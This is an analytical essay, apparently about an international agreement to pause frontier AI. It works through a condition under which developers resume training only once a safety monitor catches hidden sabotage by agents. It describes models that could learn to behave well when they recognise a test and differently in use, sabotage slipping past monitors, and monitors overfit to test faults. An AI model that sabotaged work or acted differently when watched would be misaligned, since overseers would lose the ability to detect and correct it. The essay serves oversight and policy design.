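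The superintelligence statement shows how easily this could happen. *An International Agreement* cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperformed people at everything. A broad consensus on safety would require many of them to change their minds. Such a consensus may be the right standard for superintelligence, but a pause on models only slightly stronger than today's could end only with a lower one.

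Negotiators could reduce the danger by stating a tolerable level of risk instead of demanding proof, and by testing only what the next step requires. They could also agree that if nobody had passed after two years, a panel would review the test and report whether the methods were too weak or the test was badly designed. Companies would lobby the panel to blame the test, so its members would need to be independent of the companies and publish their reasons.

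### A test that developers learn to pass

Suppose the test contains 300 planted faults, and a company trains its monitor on examples from last year's version until the monitor catches nearly everything. The monitor's score rises, but it may have learned only the habits of the people who plant the faults. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Claude models on cases like those in a test.

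A company could also train the supervised model to reduce its bad behaviour on tests. If the model can recognise a test, even this ordinary training could teach it to behave well during tests and differently in actual use, whether or not the company intends that.

An assessor can write new faults for each test and keep them secret, disguise the test as ordinary work, and compare the score with results from real use. But secrecy conflicts with the right to appeal, because a company that fails will want to see the faults it missed, and no assessor can reuse them after that. A reasonable compromise would let a few independent experts examine the full test on the company's behalf, though the company would have to trust people it had not chosen.

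### Working one condition through

Suppose five frontier developers have paused under an agreement with the following terms:

1. Trigger: no company may train a model with more effective compute than the largest existing one.
2. Test: a company's monitor must catch at least 297 of 300 acts of sabotage hidden in realistic agent work. It may raise false alarms on at most one in 10,000 harmless actions.
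3. Assessor: a government laboratory writes new faults for every attempt and keeps them secret.
4. Appeal: three outside experts can examine a disputed result and order a new test.
5. Consequence: a company that passes may train one model with up to three times the previous effective compute. A company that fails may try again after two months. A company that trains without passing may not use or sell the model.

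The pass mark separates good monitors from bad ones fairly well. A monitor that misses 1 percent of sabotage has about a 65 percent chance of passing, and one that misses 3 percent has a 2 percent chance. But if each of the five companies enters a monitor of the weaker kind every two months, they make 30 attempts in a year, and the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 45 percent. The laboratory could correct for this by giving a larger test to any company that had already failed.

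The false alarms are a bigger problem. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. One false alarm in 10,000 would mean about 100,000 a month, while Anthropic's human reviewers read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. The company could use another AI to sort the alarms, but that AI might discard the ones that mattered, and the laboratory never tested it. If people spent ten minutes reading each alarm, the company would need about 100 full-time reviewers. A frontier company could afford them, but it would have no reason to hire them unless the test covered the whole process, including the human review.

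A monitor can also pass a fair test and still miss sabotage in use. If a misaligned model attempts sabotage 100 times in a year and the monitor misses 1 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds unnoticed is about 63 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one attempt could do. The same pass mark might be high enough for a company whose agents write website code but far too low for one whose agents train their own successors.

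The most serious gap is that the laboratory tests the monitor on existing models, but a company that passes is then allowed to train one with three times as much effective compute. If the new model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, the monitor might miss 10 percent of sabotage instead of 1 percent. Approval should therefore cover only the training of the new model. Before the company used that model for any work, including AI research, the laboratory would have to isolate it and repeat the test.

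Even with that correction, governments could abandon the condition. Suppose the monitor failed the second test, and intelligence agencies reported that another country had started a secret training run. The five companies would ask for permission to use their new models, and their governments might grant it within days. The companies could still run the best monitor they had, so the work on monitoring would not be wasted. But if they had expected governments to give way, they would have spent less on monitoring from the start. The agreement would need to specify in advance what evidence of cheating could suspend the test, and which safeguards companies would have to keep while it was suspended.
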